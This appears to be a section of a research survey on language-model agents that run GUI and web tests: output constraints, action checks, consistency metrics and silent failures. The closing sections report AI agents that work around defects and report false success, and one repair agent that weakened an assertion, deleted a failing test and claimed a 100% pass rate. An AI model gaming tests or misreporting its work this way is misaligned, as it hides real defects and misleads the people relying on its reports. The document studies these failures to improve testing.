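The richer description warned the model that the tool was not the function it had to write. This corrected the mistake in six problems but introduced it in five others. Strict output eliminated the mistake, and the number of problems solved rose from 44 with the official template alone to 61. Only the constraint differed between those two versions, which is good evidence that it caused the improvement.

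The constraint was unusually effective because there was only one tool, so a model that had to name a permitted tool couldn't choose the wrong one. A GUI agent may have 50 elements to click, and because the schema permits all of them, the agent can still choose the wrong one.

Wang and Sang also found that a harness can fail to recognise a good action. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, and the harness recognised no calls in its first responses. The harness uses a template to format the tools for the model and a parser to read the model's reply. Replacing either one alone made no difference, but replacing both let the harness recognise calls in 196 responses. The tasks were the same throughout, so someone who saw only the first result might have wasted time rewriting them.

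Constraining a model's output format helps little when the format is already correct. On BFCL, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports no change in accuracy for versions of Llama and Mistral that already produced valid calls. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives an example of an error that a constraint can fix, in which a model wrote "PerPage" instead of "perPage". It also gives examples of calls that fit the schema but contain the wrong values.

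A badly designed constraint can do harm. According to *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), limiting a model to a list of tool names can remove the option of calling no tool. A GUI agent similarly needs to be allowed to wait, ask the user and report that a step is impossible. Otherwise, the constraint may replace an illegal action with a legal but wrong one, which is harder to catch.

### Checks before and after an action

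A check before an action has to compare the instruction with the details on the screen. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to add the second product to the cart when the page shows only one. A check that looked only for an "Add to cart" button would let the agent add the wrong product when it should stop.

A check after an action has to confirm that the action took effect, not just that the harness sent it. After typing text, the harness in *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) reads the text box every 0.2 seconds until the text appears, normally for up to two seconds. It can also check whether the next step's target has appeared, much as XUAT-Copilot's inspection agent does.

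The right check depends on the action. In *VLAA-GUI* (2026), a switch's label should change after the agent toggles it, and saving should produce a new file, a success message or a changed window title. The new file is the best evidence of the three, because a success message can be wrong. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) notes that some correct actions, such as picking a colour before drawing, may leave the screen unchanged.

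### An algorithm for natural-language test cases

In September 2025, Salva and Taguelmimt combined several of these checks in an algorithm for running test cases written in ordinary language. It works as follows:

1. **Readiness.** Before each navigation step, the software checks whether the page has what the step needs. For a click, a strict rule looks for a link or button with the right name. If the rule finds none, a language model judges whether the step is possible.
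2. **Navigation.** An agent carries out the step.
3. **Observation.** The software checks that the agent reported success and that the page changed.
4. **Assertion.** After the last navigation step, the software evaluates each assertion, again using a strict rule first and a language model if the rule isn't satisfied.

The verdict is Pass if every assertion holds and Fail if one doesn't. If a readiness or observation check fails, or an agent returns an error, the verdict is Inconclusive.

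In the university-website test from the first section, the verdict is Inconclusive if the agent overlooks the "ALL NEWS" link, so its mistake isn't reported as a defect in the website. But the verdict is the same if the developers have accidentally deleted the link, so someone still has to review the inconclusive runs.

The observation check is also fairly weak. If the agent clicks the wrong link and reports success, the check still passes because the page has changed. Salva and Taguelmimt saw agents report success after navigating incorrectly, which made later assertions fail.

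### Weak unsoundness and execution consistency

A sound test never fails a correct application. Because a language model can always make a mistake, Salva and Taguelmimt propose a more practical standard, weak unsoundness, which allows a test to fail a correct application only in rare circumstances.

More precisely, they consider a low-probability subset of the contexts in which the test might run, where at least one correct application can get a Fail verdict. No correct application gets a Fail verdict in any other context.

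The definition concerns only Fail verdicts on correct applications. A test that always ended as Inconclusive would meet it but be useless, and a test that missed every defect could meet it too.

To quantify "rare", Salva and Taguelmimt borrow an industrial quality level called three sigma, which requires each agent to succeed at 93.32% or more of its tasks. This is rather lenient for a long test. If a test needs ten correct decisions and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9332¹⁰, or about 50%. Many mistakes would lead to an Inconclusive verdict instead of a false Fail, but the test would still often be unusable.

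Execution consistency is how predictable a test's outcome is over repeated runs. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, the score is

1 − 2√(p(1 − p))

When a strict rule settles a check, that check scores 1. Salva and Taguelmimt multiply the readiness and navigation scores for each navigation step, then average these products with the assertion scores.

An agent that succeeds 98% of the time scores 0.72 for consistency, and so does one that succeeds only 2% of the time, because it fails consistently. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent can therefore be consistent without being reliable. Averaging the scores of a test's steps can also hide a weak step. If nine steps score 1 and one assertion scores 0, the test scores 0.9, although its verdict is effectively random.

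Salva and Taguelmimt tested eight models that can run on a local server, running each test 20 times. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's results, √(p(1 − p)), where lower is better. The three-sigma limit is about 0.25.

| Model | Readiness | Navigation | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 0.21 | Could not navigate | 0.29 |
| Mistral Devstral 24B | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
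| Qwen 3 14B | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Only Llama 3.1 70B met the limit on all three kinds of task, with an average accuracy of at least 98% on each. The other seven missed it on assertions, so even models that could click through a website often couldn't judge the result well enough. All eight are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the study excluded cloud models.

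The predicted consistency scores differed from the observed ones by an average of 2% for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 14B, but by 30% for Mistral Nemo 12B.

Salva and Taguelmimt state that tests need unambiguous actions and assertions to execute successfully, so the checks don't remove the need for clear wording. For example, some models treated "Assert that the term 'Course' is present 4 times" as meaning exactly four times, and others as at least four. The same model sometimes switched between the two readings from one run to another.

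One solution is to write steps that strict rules can evaluate. The researchers' tool recognises 12 forms of wording for such steps. These templates help because each pattern has one fixed meaning, whereas the phrases in WeChat Pay's template overlap. An agent still has to carry out the navigation.

The websites in the study weren't deliberately faulty, although some assertions were supposed to fail. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the agents would find real defects.

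### Silent failures and corrupted screens

Salva and Taguelmimt mostly had to rely on agents' own reports of successful navigation. Their November 2026 follow-up with Bardet and colleagues addresses this by looking for silent failures, in which an agent reports success but has reached the wrong screen.

The software compares each step with a run by the larger, trusted model, Llama 3.3 70B, and replaces the corrupted screen state if the two differ. The largest correction was to the navigation score of Qwen 2.5 3B, which had looked good at navigation in the 2025 study.

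Bardet and colleagues also divided the work among five agents. Two carry out clicks and fill in fields, two check whether the page is ready for those actions, and one evaluates assertions. They tested 11 models with 3 to 27 billion parameters and found that the same model could be good at one job and poor at another. Mistral Nemo 12B, for instance, succeeded every time at filling in fields and at both readiness checks, but did worse at clicking and assertions. They suggest giving each job to a model that does it well, but have not yet tested such combinations on whole test cases.

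The method is better suited to choosing models than to everyday testing. A team that must run the larger model at every step gains little from using a smaller one. Carrying out each step twice could also repeat an action, such as placing an order, unless the team can copy the test environment. And if the trusted model makes a mistake, the software may record a correct step as a failure.

### Workarounds that hide defects

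In one test from *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?*, the agent has to type a comment on a listing and click "Cancel". Afterwards, the text fields should be empty and the comment should not appear on the page. The website has no Cancel button, so the agent should report a failure at the "Cancel" step.

Suppose the website was supposed to have the button but didn't, and the test step said only "Cancel the comment". The agent could reasonably delete the text instead. The fields would be empty, the comment would not appear, and the test would pass. Nobody would learn that the button was missing, because the vague step let the agent work around the defect.

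An agent that does this can have a higher pass rate than a better tester. Suppose 100 tests include ten that should reveal real defects:

| Result | Agent that follows the steps | Agent that works around problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 88 | 97 |
| Real defects reported | 10 | 3 |
| False alarms | 2 | 0 |

The second agent passes nine more tests but misses seven defects.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this behaviour "goal-oriented masking" in *GUITester*. They created 143 tasks that lead agents to 26 known defects in Android apps. Even when prompted to look for defects, the best existing agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, reported the right defect in only 16.7% of tasks on a single run. Some agents worked around an unresponsive button, and others assumed they had clicked in the wrong place.

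In Gao and colleagues' own system, one agent watches for anything unexpected and stops the current subtask before the clicking agent can work around it. Another agent then decides whether the app or the clicking agent was at fault. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B still doing the clicking, detection rose to 28.1%. But the system also raised false alarms. For example, it reported a slow page as a dead link.

False alarms are a problem for test agents. *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* evaluated PinATA, the best agent in the paper, with GPT-4o. It caught 88% of the tests that should fail but passed only 57% of those that should pass. Azevedo and colleagues' infotainment agents reported 13 defects, eight of which were false alarms. A team that has to investigate this many false alarms will understandably want a higher pass rate.

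A looser definition of success raises the reported success rate. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) reports 93% success when only 80% of a test's steps must be correct, and 71% when all of them must be. But under the looser definition, a test can count as successful even if the agent gets wrong the step that would have revealed the defect.

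An agent can also get a passing result by changing the tests. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes an agent that repaired failing tests. In one case, it replaced a check that a value was exactly 5 with one that accepted almost any value other than zero. In another, it deleted the failing test and reported that 100% of the remaining tests had passed. Lee recommends that a person review any change to a test's assertions or scope.

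The same precaution makes sense when rewriting instructions. Adding "Use numeric keyboard" helps the agent enter a password without changing what the test checks. But if agents keep failing to find the Cancel button, and someone changes "click Cancel" to "clear the comment", the test will pass because it no longer checks for the button.
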